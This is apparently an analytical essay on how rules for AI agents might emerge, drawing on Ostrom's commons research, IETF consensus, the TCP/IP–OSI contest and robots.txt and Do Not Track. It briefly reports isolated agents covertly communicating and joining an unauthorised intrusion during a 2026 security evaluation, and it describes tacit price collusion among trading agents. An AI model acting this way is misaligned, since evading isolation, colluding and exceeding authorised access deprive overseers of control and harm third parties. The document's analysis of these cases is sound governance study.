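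The reply is convincing about the naming game. The dispute matters less for predicting how deployed agents will behave, since they have the same training as the agents tested, but it matters more for dilemmas, where a model might cooperate when it recognises a test and then cheat in an ordinary purchase.

Matching behaviour is not enough to establish a norm either. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers also need to measure expectations, meaning what agents believe others do and what they believe others think they should do. An agent that uses M only because M matched last time will drop M when using it is no longer rewarded. Likewise, an agent that identifies itself only because sites currently reward it would stop if the rewards ended.

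In all these games the researchers set the agents' goals, and no owner stepped in when a rule became inconvenient. A deployed agent works for someone who can rewrite its instructions. If honest identification began to reduce a provider's sales, the provider could quickly change its agents' behavior, whatever habits they had formed. The experiments are therefore better evidence about formats that agents improvise among themselves than about rules that firms will accept.

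Most of these games also include nobody outside the group, so a convention that hurts outsiders would count as a success. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through a hypothetical scenario of tacit collusion in an energy market, where trading agents keep prices high without agreeing to. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a real case from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during a security evaluation found a way to communicate, developed shared conventions and joined in an unauthorised intrusion into another company's systems.

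Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence that a rule is good than agreement among people, because, as Törnberg notes, nominally separate agents may share a model, its training data and its errors. Suppose an agent judges correctly 70% of the time whether a proposed rule is fair. If 11 agents err independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. If all 11 run on one model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more copies would not help. Real agents probably fall somewhere between these cases. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the norms that agents ended up with depended much more on the model than on whether they started out altruistic or selfish.

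Using several models helps only if their errors differ and the strongest model doesn't sway the rest. For AI systems that review scientific work, Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each one's judgement before it sees the others'.

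## Ostrom's self-governed commons and polycentric governance

In the fishing games, researchers supplied the voting procedure and the penalties, but real communities have had to invent their own, often for resources that are easy to ruin. Economists call a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out and whatever one user takes is unavailable to others. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all, where each herder gains by adding animals but the herders together destroy the grass. Many scholars concluded that such resources need either government control or private owners.

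In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) set out to show that users can also govern a resource themselves. She objected above all to the assumption that they cannot change their situation. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2010) noted that investigators deliberately keep the suspects in a prisoner's dilemma apart. People who share a lake, however, can talk to each other and change the rules.

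### Sharing water in Valencia

Around Valencia in eastern Spain, eight main canals carry water from the river Turia to farms, most of them smaller than a hectare. In 1435, 84 farmers who shared two of the canals met at a monastery and approved written rules on who had a right to water, how to share it in bad years and what fines to charge.

When water is fairly short, as it usually is, it passes along each channel in a fixed order. When it reaches a farmer, he opens his gate and takes what his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. Nobody knows exactly when his turn will come, so a farmer who expects it soon works near the canal, where he can easily watch the people ahead of him. The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol. The ditch-riders work for the syndic, a farmer the others elect to run the canal, who can lose the job if he shares the water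 unfairly.

A farmer can take a complaint about a neighbour, a ditch-rider or the syndic to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a court made up of the syndics. It meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral, without lawyers and in front of a crowd. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the verdict. The others decide on the spot under that canal's rules. The court still meets every week, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

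The best record of penalties comes from Castellón, which ran a similar system. Accusations by guards and farmers led to 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Farmers made about a third of the accusations, and the accuser kept a third of the fine. Stolen water could save a whole crop in a dry season. The rules allowed heavy fines, but a typical offender paid a few pennies at most. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water. The books record roughly 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Even if guards missed three thefts in four, the rate would be only about 3%.

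The fines were too small to make theft unprofitable. But a thief also lost face in front of the neighbours, and about a third of the farmers dealt with a guard in any given year, so everyone knew that the guards were at work. Someone who will follow a rule as long as others do may need that reassurance more than a threat. A harsh fine for one lapse in a desperate season could turn a normally cooperative farmer against the system. The Economic History Society's *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, on water trials in the Spanish town of Mula between 1851 and 1948, goes further, arguing that allowing some offences can leave a community better off.

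Repeat offenders could face much harsher penalties. In the Japanese mountain villages Ostrom described, a patrolling "detective" might settle a minor first offence for some cash and sake. The village could also keep the illegal harvest and hold the offender's tools and horses until he paid a fine, and in extreme cases it banished people. Ostrom and her colleagues found no community that used the strategy in the repeated-game calculation, which ends cooperation permanently after one breach.

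These communities operated within the state. In Murcia, south of Valencia, the mayor presides over the farmers' water court and breaks ties. Ostrom's account of Valencia may also need revision. *Las huertas valencianas* (Peris-Albentosa, 2015) compares it with research published since the 1980s and calls for an update.

### The eight principles and how they held up

Ostrom first hoped to find the specific rules that made communities succeed. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and found 27 rules about who could use a resource and 112 about what they could take, but none that worked everywhere. She therefore looked for more general features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked, and identified eight design principles.

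Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested Ostrom's design principles against 91 later studies. They drew 77 cases from these studies and recorded, for each case, whether each principle was present and whether the community managed its resource successfully. A case supports a principle if the principle was present and management succeeded, or if the principle was absent and management failed. They also split three of the principles in two.

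| Principle | What it requires | Supporting cases for each contrary case |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | 5.3 (users), 2.2 (resource) |
| Rules that fit | Rules suit local conditions, and users' benefits match their contributions | 5.0 (conditions), 10.0 (contributions) |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | 2.8 |
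| Monitoring | Monitors check on the users and the resource, and answer to the users | 3.8 (monitors exist), 11.7 (they answer to users) |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence | 2.3 |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | 3.2 |
| Right to organise | Governments do not challenge the users' right to make rules | 2.2 |
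| Nested enterprises | Governance has several layers, with smaller units inside larger ones | 2.0 |

Nested enterprises had the weakest support of the conditions tested. They were present in 27 of 31 successes but also in 13 of 20 failures, and the link with success was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Clear resource boundaries, the right to organise and graduated sanctions had only slightly stronger support. The best-supported condition was that monitors answer to the users, which was true of 27 of 29 successes and only one of nine failures.

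These figures show association, and causation can run the other way. A study of Indian forests in the review found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is in trouble. Some of the ratios rest on few cases, such as 22 for the match between benefits and contributions. Cox and colleagues conclude that the principles are well supported for communities that manage natural resources, but they did not test the principles on larger systems.

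### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* by letting players make agreements, fine one another, or do both, with no outside enforcer.

Eight players each received tokens and divided them between a safe market with a fixed return and a shared pool that paid less per token as more tokens went in. The group's extra earnings from the pool were proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), where *X* is the total number of tokens in it, so they peaked at 36 tokens. But if the other seven players have put in 56 tokens, the last player's extra earnings from adding *x* tokens are proportional to *x*(16 − *x*), so that player does best by adding 8. If everyone reasons this way, the total is 64 and the group gets about 40% of the maximum extra earnings.

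Players who could neither talk nor punish did even worse than this. Repeated face-to-face discussion raised earnings a great deal, although promises were not binding and players could see only the group's total, so they had to scold overusers without knowing who they were. Fines without discussion reduced overuse, but players fined one another so often that the cost outweighed the gain. Some fines looked like revenge. Groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum after paying the fines. Those groups chose to have fines, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

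Later experiments found that talk helps, but their results on fines were mixed. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, used a game with what they considered more realistic payoffs and found that fines raised neither cooperation nor yield, with or without agreements. Agreements worked significantly better. In an experiment by Noussair, where some players gained more from cooperation than others, talk and punishment together worked better than either alone but still left groups far below the maximum. Firms that deal with AI agents also have unequal stakes, so Noussair's experiment may be the closer comparison.

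In the Nobel lecture, Ostrom also describes an experiment that compared talk with outside regulation. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis had Colombian villagers decide how much time to spend harvesting from a forest. In five villages the players could talk. In five others the researchers announced a legal limit, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding it. Players subject to the limit took more from the forest than players who could talk. The result is evidence against weakly enforced regulation, but it gives little evidence about a regulator that inspects often.

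### Many centres of decision

Seven of Valencia's canal communities each ran their own canal, and their syndics could meet after the Thursday court to agree on how to handle low water. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom (Elinor Ostrom's husband), Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren named this kind of arrangement in a study of American metropolitan areas, whose overlapping local governments critics considered chaotic. They called these areas polycentric because they had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other".

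Independent centres form a system only if they take each other into account, which they can do by competing, by making contracts and cooperative agreements, or by using a central mechanism to resolve conflicts. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors treated whether the centres in a given place do this as an empirical question. Courts and other public authorities are therefore compatible with polycentric governance, and may be necessary to it.

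Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the idea of polycentric governance on policing in the 1970s. They found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods, although reformers had expected large departments to be more efficient. Ostrom explained results like these by arguing that smaller cities monitor performance better, dissatisfied residents can move away, and small towns can switch to another supplier. For specialised services such as radio communication and crime laboratories, however, areas with only a few suppliers did better. A shared register of AI agents or of their past misconduct might resemble a crime laboratory, which many independent bodies use but few need to run.

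A polycentric arrangement can fail when the centres share a resource but no rules. Ostrom noted that Swiss villages rarely overgrazed their alpine meadows, except where several villages used one meadow without common rules. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) finds a similar gap among OpenClaw agents, which individuals run on their own machines or cloud accounts. The agents connect through shared protocols, a public registry of add-on skills and Moltbook, a social network for agents. Ruan looked for 64 governance functions and found public evidence of at most 19% of them, with no coordination between the existing institutions.

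The percentage depends heavily on the checklist, which comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons and includes counterparts of kinship and moral community that an agent network may not need. Ruan considered Ostrom's framework and set it aside as less systematic. The security record is easier to interpret. An attack put 1,184 malicious skills into circulation, and a breach of Moltbook exposed 1.5 million tokens that agents use to log in.

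Shopping agents are somewhat better off, because providers, shops and payment firms compete with one another and sign contracts. But if Muse misreads an order at a shop that has no agreement with Meta, only a court has authority over both companies, and few people would sue over a purchase as small as a coat.

### The principles applied to AI agents

It isn't obvious that AI agents share a commons, since each shop owns its website and can shut agents out. The nearest equivalent is shops' willingness to deal with agents at all. Every disguised or careless agent reduces that willingness a little, and an honest provider cannot stop its rivals from deploying such agents.

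The open web lacks clear boundaries. Target can tie an agent's permissions to a customer's account, but most websites can't tell an authorised agent from a fraudulent one, and anyone can publish a skill to OpenClaw's registry. In contrast, in Törbel, a Swiss village Ostrom described in detail, buying land gave an outsider no right to the shared pasture, and existing members decided whom to admit.

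Rules for agents tend to suit local conditions. Resy has scarce restaurant tables to protect, while Target wants to sell goods. The drawback is that an agent faces a different rule at each site. Benefits and losses are also poorly matched, since providers profit from agents while users bear the losses from the agents' mistakes. Cox and colleagues found that a good match between the two is one of the conditions most closely tied to success.

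Monitoring AI agents should be easy, because software can record its own actions. It was easy in Törbel too, where officials had to count each family's cows to work out its share of the cheese, and so could see who had sent too many. But as in the dispute over the coat, each record belongs to a company with an interest in the outcome. Nobody monitors agents on behalf of everyone who deals with them, so the best-supported of Ostrom's principles is missing.

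Graduated sanctions are mostly missing as well. Resy's threat to delete accounts is closer to banishment than to a fine of a few pennies. A shop could first slow an agent down, then ask for a person's confirmation, then demand a deposit, and only then block it. But a shop can escalate only if it knows about earlier offences, which requires an identifier that the offender can't discard. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, adds that sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. For buildings, Ghoroghi proposes an independent checker that stops forbidden commands before they run. Stripe's single-use card is similar, because an agent can't spend it twice. Neither approach would have prevented the coat's return, because that was a permitted action.

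It is debatable whether those affected have a say. Anyone can take part in the IETF, which may be enough for technical standards. The user with the missing coat had no part in writing Target's terms, though she could shop elsewhere. Ostrom valued the ability to leave, but her principle requires that most of the people a rule affects be able to take part in changing it.

Cheap and impartial dispute resolution is missing. Target itself judges disputes about agents used on its accounts, whereas a Valencian syndic had to stand aside from cases about his own canal. The right to organise is largely in place, because firms can write their own terms for agents within ordinary contract law. Nesting is only half in place. Cox and colleagues distinguish vertical links, between a group and the larger bodies above it, from horizontal links between groups. Shops have vertical links, since their terms sit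 inside contract law and the payment system, but they have no common body like the syndics' meeting to agree on how to treat a misbehaving agent. Since nesting had the weakest support of the eight principles, the lack of horizontal links probably matters less than the lack of independent monitoring.

Putting Ostrom's principles into software does not remove these problems. According to Ghoroghi, Pitt and colleagues showed in 2012 that engineers can write the principles as formal rules and run them in an electronic institution, a system that admits agents and applies sanctions. This shows that the principles are precise enough to program, but not whether rival firms would join such an institution or stay when it ruled against them. Ghoroghi's own paper is a research agenda and has not yet answered such questions for buildings.

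### Agents or firms as the community

The farmers Ostrom studied were few enough to know one another, and their families stayed for generations. Törbel had about 600 people, and medieval Castellón about 1,000 households. Moltbook has more than 770,000 registered agents, and Ruan reports that about 12% of them were active during one study. An owner can copy, delete or rename an agent, and two agents that deal with each other may have rival owners. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successes depended on something more basic than her principles, a "community of mutually vulnerable actors". Agents whose owners can replace them in seconds hardly meet that condition.

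One reply is that the community consists of firms. Large agent providers, payment companies and retailers are fairly few and long-lived, and they deal with each other constantly. Copying matters less if the provider answers for every copy. The Japanese villages faced a similar problem and gave rights to households instead of individuals, so a large family gained no advantage from its numbers. A household needed the village's permission to split in two. Shops could similarly set limits for each provider, however many agents it runs, and refuse to treat a provider's new brand as a newcomer.

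Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, also connects Ostrom's principles with firms, but applies them mainly to agents inside a company. Harré calls the principles "alignment operators", meaning mechanisms that change how people and AI systems interact so that they cooperate. Harré takes the principles from work on fisheries and forests as a starting point and builds them into a mathematical model. However, a company can impose rules on the agents it owns, so even if the principles fit well there, that would be weak evidence about agents that belong to competitors.

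The reply works best for companies like Meta and Stripe, and leaves out anyone who assembles an agent at home. Even firms are not equally vulnerable to each other. A small shop that blocks Muse may lose customers, while Meta would hardly notice losing the shop. Cox and colleagues report a related pattern in natural commons, where cooperation tends to weaken once users no longer depend on the resource. A community made up only of firms would also exclude the people who bear the losses. In Valencia, by contrast, the farmers who went short when someone stole water had a say in the rules the court applied.

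## Rough consensus and the spread of internet protocols

Ostrom's farmers knew their neighbours, but the organisations that joined the early internet were mostly strangers and often competitors. They still came to use the same protocols. In scale, at least, the internet is a closer precedent for AI agents than a village canal.

### How a draft becomes a standard

The IETF is now rewriting its own rules through much the same process it uses for technical protocols. Anyone can begin by posting an Internet-Draft, a working document with no formal status that expires after six months unless someone updates it. Salz and Bradner (2025) wrote their draft, *The Internet Standards Process*, as individuals.

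Most drafts that get further go through a working group, whose charter limits what it may work on. The charter in IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* allows the procon group to make only "narrow updates" to the IETF's governance documents. After the group adopted the draft, any change needed the group's agreement. The IETF AIPREF Working Group's *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF* explains that the chairs issue a working-group last call once they and the editors think they have dealt with every open issue. The draft had reached this stage by July 2026.

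Salz and Bradner (2026) describe the remaining steps in the group's version of the text. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, a committee of senior IETF participants, reviews the document and announces a last call to the whole IETF. Anyone may comment for at least two weeks if a working group wrote the document, and usually for at least four if not. If the committee approves, the RFC Editor publishes the document as a Request for Comments (RFC), a name that dates from the series' informal beginnings. A new protocol normally enters as a Proposed Standard, which usually requires no working software. To become an Internet Standard, it must spend at least six months at that level, and at least two independent implementations must work together in widespread use. People who think a working group has made a technical mistake or ignored their views can appeal as far as the Internet Architecture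 Board. By design, there is no deadline for deciding appeals.

Publishing an internet standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. Alvestrand (2004), in *IETF Mission Statement*, defines a standard as an agreed description of how to do something, for people who choose to do it, and says the IETF does not try to mandate or police its use. A firm that ignores the standard loses only the ability to interoperate with those who follow it, though for many protocols that is a heavy loss.

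### Answering objections

Because the IETF has no members, it cannot define who may vote, so its working groups decide by rough consensus. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) explains that the group must answer every technical objection but need not accommodate it. Suppose someone objects that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. The others may agree but reply that they already have a lot of code like X and that an untested design is riskier. If the chair judges that the group has seriously considered the point, the work can proceed even if the objector is still unhappy.

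Numbers matter much less than they would in a vote. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people support a protocol and a few object that it will congest the network because it has no way of slowing down. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus. In another example, a handful of experts reject an algorithm that suits one participant's hardware, and he recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to demand it. The chair asks them for new information and gets no reply, so the chair can declare rough consensus despite the hundred objectors.

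Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal. A hum shows roughly where support lies without producing a count that people might mistake for a result. Resnick wants chairs to use it to decide which proposal to discuss first, and mentions groups that flipped a coin for the same purpose. He also warns against "horse-trading", in which two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals and adopt both, leaving two unanswered problems in the standard.

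Practice often falls short of this. Resnick wrote partly because he thought many working groups had slipped into majority rule. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), a comment on an earlier draft, objected that he was changing the IETF's practice instead of clarifying it, since the existing guidelines let the dominant view prevail. Those guidelines say that 51% agreement is not enough for rough consensus and that 99% is better than rough.

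Rough consensus suits disputes that have a technical answer. A chair can judge whether a protocol will congest a network, but no test will settle an objection about interests, such as "this rule makes me pay for your agent's mistake." Resnick tells chairs to separate choices that are merely unappealing from those that won't work. A liability rule that users dislike could easily pass that standard, particularly if no users take part in the discussion.

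In July 1992 the computer scientist David Clark gave the IETF its best-known motto when he said that its participants reject "kings, presidents and voting" and believe in "rough consensus and running code". Running code means that a working program counts for more than an elegant design on paper. The motto came at the end of a long contest in which working programs had mattered a great deal.

### How TCP/IP beat OSI

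TCP/IP is a pair of protocols that carries most internet traffic. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves packets of data between networks, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts them back in order and resends any that go missing. Its main rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began to develop in the late 1970s. The historian Andrew Russell writes in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI: The Internet That Wasn't* (2013) that by the mid-1980s, computer makers, telephone companies and governments all backed OSI, and its victory seemed inevitable.

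Any interested party could join the OSI committees, and everyone who came had a market to protect. IBM's delegates steered the discussion in IBM's favor. Computer scientists wanted a network that treated each packet separately, while telephone engineers wanted one that set up a connection first, as a phone call does. The committees settled the dispute by including both designs, which made OSI larger and more complicated. This is close to what Resnick calls horse-trading. ISO also sold its standards as paper copies, one at a time.

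TCP/IP was free to try because ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had paid for versions that ran on popular operating systems, including Unix from the University of California, Berkeley. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) reports that many people consider the free Berkeley code the main reason IP beat IPX, a commercial rival with an arguably better design.

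The US government then tried to mandate OSI. In August 1988 it adopted a purchasing standard, the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP). According to NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), the standard's protocols became mandatory in federal contracts for network products on 15 August 1990. In 1987 the Defense Department had planned to make OSI its only mandatory protocol suite two years after GOSIP's approval.

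The mandate didn't hold, partly because OSI products were scarce. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* describes agencies buying proven TCP/IP products while facing this shortage and a bewildering choice of OSI protocols. Even the Corporation for Open Systems, a nonprofit set up to test OSI products, picked TCP/IP for its own internal network in 1987, because the computer maker Sun did not yet support OSI. GOSIP also let agencies buy other protocols alongside OSI, and agency heads could grant waivers. In May 1995 the government dropped the requirement, and NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) allowed agencies to use open, voluntary standards, including the IETF's.

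Historians and participants disagree about how much the committees were to blame. The network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013), replying to Russell on an internet history mailing list, thought Russell's account was largely accurate but focused too much on the standards process. TCP/IP had a head start, and a larger network is more useful to join. In *The Business of Internetworking* (2022), Russell and two co-authors give more credit to start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold equipment to large organisations that wanted to connect their computers quickly. These explanations are fairly compatible. In the coordination game, a format with an early lead attracts new users, and free code is a good way to get that lead.

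Russell also describes a "palace revolt" at the July 1992 meeting where Clark spoke. The internet was outgrowing its address system, and several leaders proposed replacing it with OSI technology. Hundreds of engineers protested and then removed the leaders. Dave Crocker (2013), then on the IETF's steering group, calls this account a gross mischaracterisation. He recalls that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of winning, and that people were angry because the board had chosen it before the community finished its evaluation. If Crocker is right, the engineers were defending the procedure more than rejecting OSI.

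### Government as funder and customer

TCP/IP's success is weak evidence that rules can emerge without public authority. The US government paid for its design. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, ARPANET, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. The National Science Foundation later paid for NSFNET, a national backbone that ran on TCP/IP and did not allow commercial traffic until 1992. The Internet Hall of Fame (2015) blames the collapse of OSI, a rival set of protocols, on a cumbersome process, but notes that both agencies supported the internet steadily throughout the 1980s.

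Public money also spared the designers some arguments. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a message in which Andrew Sullivan, summarising a book by Russell, says that OSI's governance was in an important sense more open. The people who built TCP/IP had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department. Firms that write rules for AI agents today are much more like the OSI delegates, because each has a product to protect.

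ARPA's order worked and the Commerce Department's failed, probably because ARPA had more leverage and asked for something that already existed. ARPA ran the network, so it could cut off anyone who refused. It had already paid for working code, and there were few enough computers for everyone to change at about the same time. The Commerce Department controlled only what federal agencies bought, and it asked for products that many vendors had not finished. For AI agents, a private gatekeeper such as a payment company could use similar leverage by refusing transactions in any format but its own.

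No internet regulator wrote or enforced TCP/IP, however, and most organisations that adopted it in the 1990s had not been ordered to. The government's role was to bring the protocol to the point where joining was attractive.

### What makes a protocol spread

Thaler and Aboba, writing for the Internet Architecture Board, compared protocols that spread with others that didn't and listed seven factors in early success. The table applies these factors to HTTP, the web's protocol, and to inter-domain multicast, which never caught on. Multicast lets a sender transmit one copy of a video stream, which routers duplicate only where the viewers' paths divide. Inter-domain multicast does this across networks with different owners.

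| Factor | HTTP | Inter-domain multicast |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits exceed costs for those who must change | Yes | Unclear |
| Early adopters benefit before others join | Yes | Poor |
| Free code | Server code yes, browser code for academic use at first | Yes |
| No legal or financial restrictions | Free academic licences; other claims surfaced later | Yes |
| Open specification | Yes | Yes |
| Open maintenance process | Not at first | Yes |
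| Good technical design | Fair | Debatable |

Multicast did at least as well as HTTP on all four kinds of openness, but it failed because it gave each party no reason to adopt it before others did. Early web browsers could also read files on older services, so installing one was useful even when there were few websites. Multicast needed support from every router between the sender and a viewer. If a path crosses 15 routers and each independently has a 90% chance of supporting multicast, the chance that the whole path works is only 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. Router owners also paid for the change, while applications got most of the benefit. A network that charged customers by the amount of data they sent could even lose revenue. Video services instead sent many separate copies, which wasted capacity but required nobody else's cooperation.

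The same reasoning helps explain why IPv6, the replacement for IP's crowded address system, took so long to spread. The internet community defined it in 1996, but Russell reports that it carried only about 1% of traffic in 2013. Its use has grown a great deal since. For many years, though, organisations could also cope with the address shortage by using network address translation, which lets many devices share one address. A household or company can install it without asking anyone, and Thaler and Aboba count it as a success for that reason, although it breaks some applications.

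Thaler and Aboba conclude that meeting a real need and rewarding early adopters matter most to a protocol's success, and that technical quality matters little at first. Security also matters little until a protocol is popular enough to attack. HTTP spread even though its early versions could not keep credit card numbers confidential. A format for identifying AI agents could similarly spread while it was still easy to forge. Their evidence is limited because they picked a sample of cases and scored them after the outcomes were known, but openness and quality do not easily explain the multicast case.

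### Interoperability and restraint

Each of the successful protocols let its adopters do something they wanted to do. Their incentives are different with a rule of conduct, because it requires them to give something up.

Suppose that adopting a shared order format costs a firm 1 and earns it 4*p*, where *p* is the share of other firms that use the format. Adoption is profitable once *p* exceeds a quarter, and each new adopter makes the format more attractive to the rest. Now suppose that agents must not pose as people, and that a provider loses 1 in access by keeping this rule. When a share *p* of providers keep it, shops trust agents more, which is worth 4*p* to every provider, including those that break it. A provider therefore earns 4*p* − 1 by keeping the rule and 4*p* by breaking it. If there are many providers, one firm's conduct barely changes *p*, so breaking the rule is better by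 1 however many others keep it. This is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each provider earns 3 if all keep the rule and nothing if none do. Unlike the format, the rule never becomes worth keeping just because more providers keep it.

The IETF publishes advice on conduct as well as protocols. Salz and Bradner note that the internet consists of networks whose operators have diverse goals, and that good service requires them to follow some common guidelines. The IETF issues these as Best Current Practices, which go through a similar review and have no more force than its protocols. Robots.txt, the file in which website operators ask automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages, also depends on crawler operators choosing to comply.

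TCP shows that restraint can sometimes spread as part of a useful protocol. Since the late 1980s, standard versions of TCP have slowed down when they detect congestion, even though a sender that didn't could often take capacity from others. This restraint has largely held because it comes with the operating system and few users have reason to change it. An agent provider is in a different position because it writes its own software and can measure what it loses each time it holds back.

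Shops could also use a shared format to make good conduct a condition of something the firm wants, as the law-merchant model suggested for logs. An IETF working group is now trying to standardise a format for signing agents' requests. A shop could admit only agents that sign their requests this way and shut out any provider whose agents misbehave. It would still miss breaches it cannot see, since a log can follow a standard format and still leave out the provider's mistakes.

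## Voluntary signals on the web: robots.txt, Do Not Track and AI preferences

Since the 1990s, site owners, browser makers and standards bodies have used machine-readable signals to ask companies to limit what they do on the web. Site owners use robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, which pages to avoid. Browsers used Do Not Track to ask companies not to follow people from site to site, but the effort failed. An IETF group is now trying to agree on a format for site owners to tell AI companies how their pages may be used.

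### Robots.txt

In the web's early years, some crawlers requested pages so quickly that they overloaded servers. In 1994 Martijn Koster, who ran one of the first web indexes, proposed that each site keep a text file at a fixed address, listing the areas that crawlers should avoid. Members of a mailing list for crawler authors agreed on the format that June. Koster's description of it acknowledged that nobody enforced it. A file might read:

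```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data. The site's owner uses the first group of lines to ask it to stay off the whole site, and the second to ask every crawler not named in the file to avoid the checkout pages. A crawler follows the group that names it and ignores the general one.

Search engines probably obeyed robots.txt because they lost very little by doing so. Most of the pages that sites excluded, such as checkout forms and endless calendars, were useless in search results. Sites wanted visitors from search engines, so few shut out their crawlers entirely. A crawler that ignored the file also showed up in the server's logs, and the site could block it. The IETF published the format as a proposed standard, RFC 9309, in September 2022, 28 years after the mailing list agreed on it.

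AI has changed these incentives. A search engine sends readers to a publisher, but a chatbot trained on the publisher's articles may answer readers without sending anyone. Publishers therefore have more reason to refuse crawlers, and AI developers lose more if they obey those refusals. Breaches are also harder to detect, because a server log records that a crawler fetched a page but not whether the page went into a training set.

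Robots.txt was never meant to control what happens to a page after a crawler fetches it, as Google's Gary Illyes said in a video described by Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*. Companies have worked around this by giving crawlers different names for different purposes. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search, so a site can refuse one and admit the other. Google lets sites refuse some AI uses by listing the name Google-Extended in robots.txt. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, it covers training Gemini models and "grounding" in the Gemini app, which means basing an answer on pages found for that question. It does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI answers in Google's search engine.

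Many sites now use robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it checks block the crawler of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of the web, while 38.5% block ByteDance's and about 38% block GPTBot. These figures count sites' requests and don't measure whether crawlers comply.

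AI crawlers may check robots.txt often even though few of their requests are for it. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites data from ScalePost, which tracked more than 50 publisher properties for 30 days. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests, of which only 0.15%, or about 1.5 million, were for robots.txt. Across 50 properties, that averages about 250 requests a day from each company to each property, while RFC 9309 advises crawlers to refresh their copy of the file only about once a day. Some crawlers could still never read the file, and those that read it may not obey it. Testing compliance would require comparing each page request with the rules in force at the time, and even that would miss crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers.

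Agents that act for a user are a separate problem. OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a person asks ChatGPT to, will comply with robots.txt, as PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports. One argument for this is that a browser doesn't check robots.txt before opening a page, and an agent that visits one shop to return a pair of boots is arguably closer to a browser than to a crawler. But the same argument would exempt an agent that reads 200 shops' pages to answer one question. If other providers adopt OpenAI's position, robots.txt, the web's most successful convention of restraint, will not apply to personal agents.

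### Do Not Track

Do Not Track let users ask websites not to track them. A browser with the setting turned on added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent to a website. Firefox introduced the setting in 2011, and the other major browsers followed. The signal was easy to send and read, but nothing obliged recipients to act on it.

A W3C working group started in 2011 to define what companies should do when they receive a Do Not Track signal. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about a person's visits to unrelated sites. Advertising companies were more willing to stop using that data to choose ads, but they wanted to keep collecting it to measure audiences and detect fraud. The group also disagreed about who had to comply. A strict rule for "third parties", the advertising and analytics firms whose code runs inside other companies' pages, would have put less pressure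 on companies such as Google and Facebook, which could learn a lot about people from their own sites.

In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default expressed Microsoft's choice, not the user's. They also had a financial reason to object, because honouring the signal costs more as more people use it. For example, a network might earn $3 from a thousand visits it can track and $1 from a thousand it can't. If 5% of visitors sent the signal, obeying it would cost 10 cents per thousand visits, about 3% of revenue. If browsers sent it for half of all visitors, the cost would rise to $1, a third of revenue.

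The main US advertising alliance left the W3C's Do Not Track group in 2013. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the signal or planned to. Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser the same year, partly because sites could use the signal to help tell visitors apart.

### Global Privacy Control

A coalition of publishers, browser makers and privacy researchers launched Global Privacy Control in 2020. It is technically almost the same signal.

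| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| **What the browser sends** | "DNT: 1" | "Sec-GPC: 1" |
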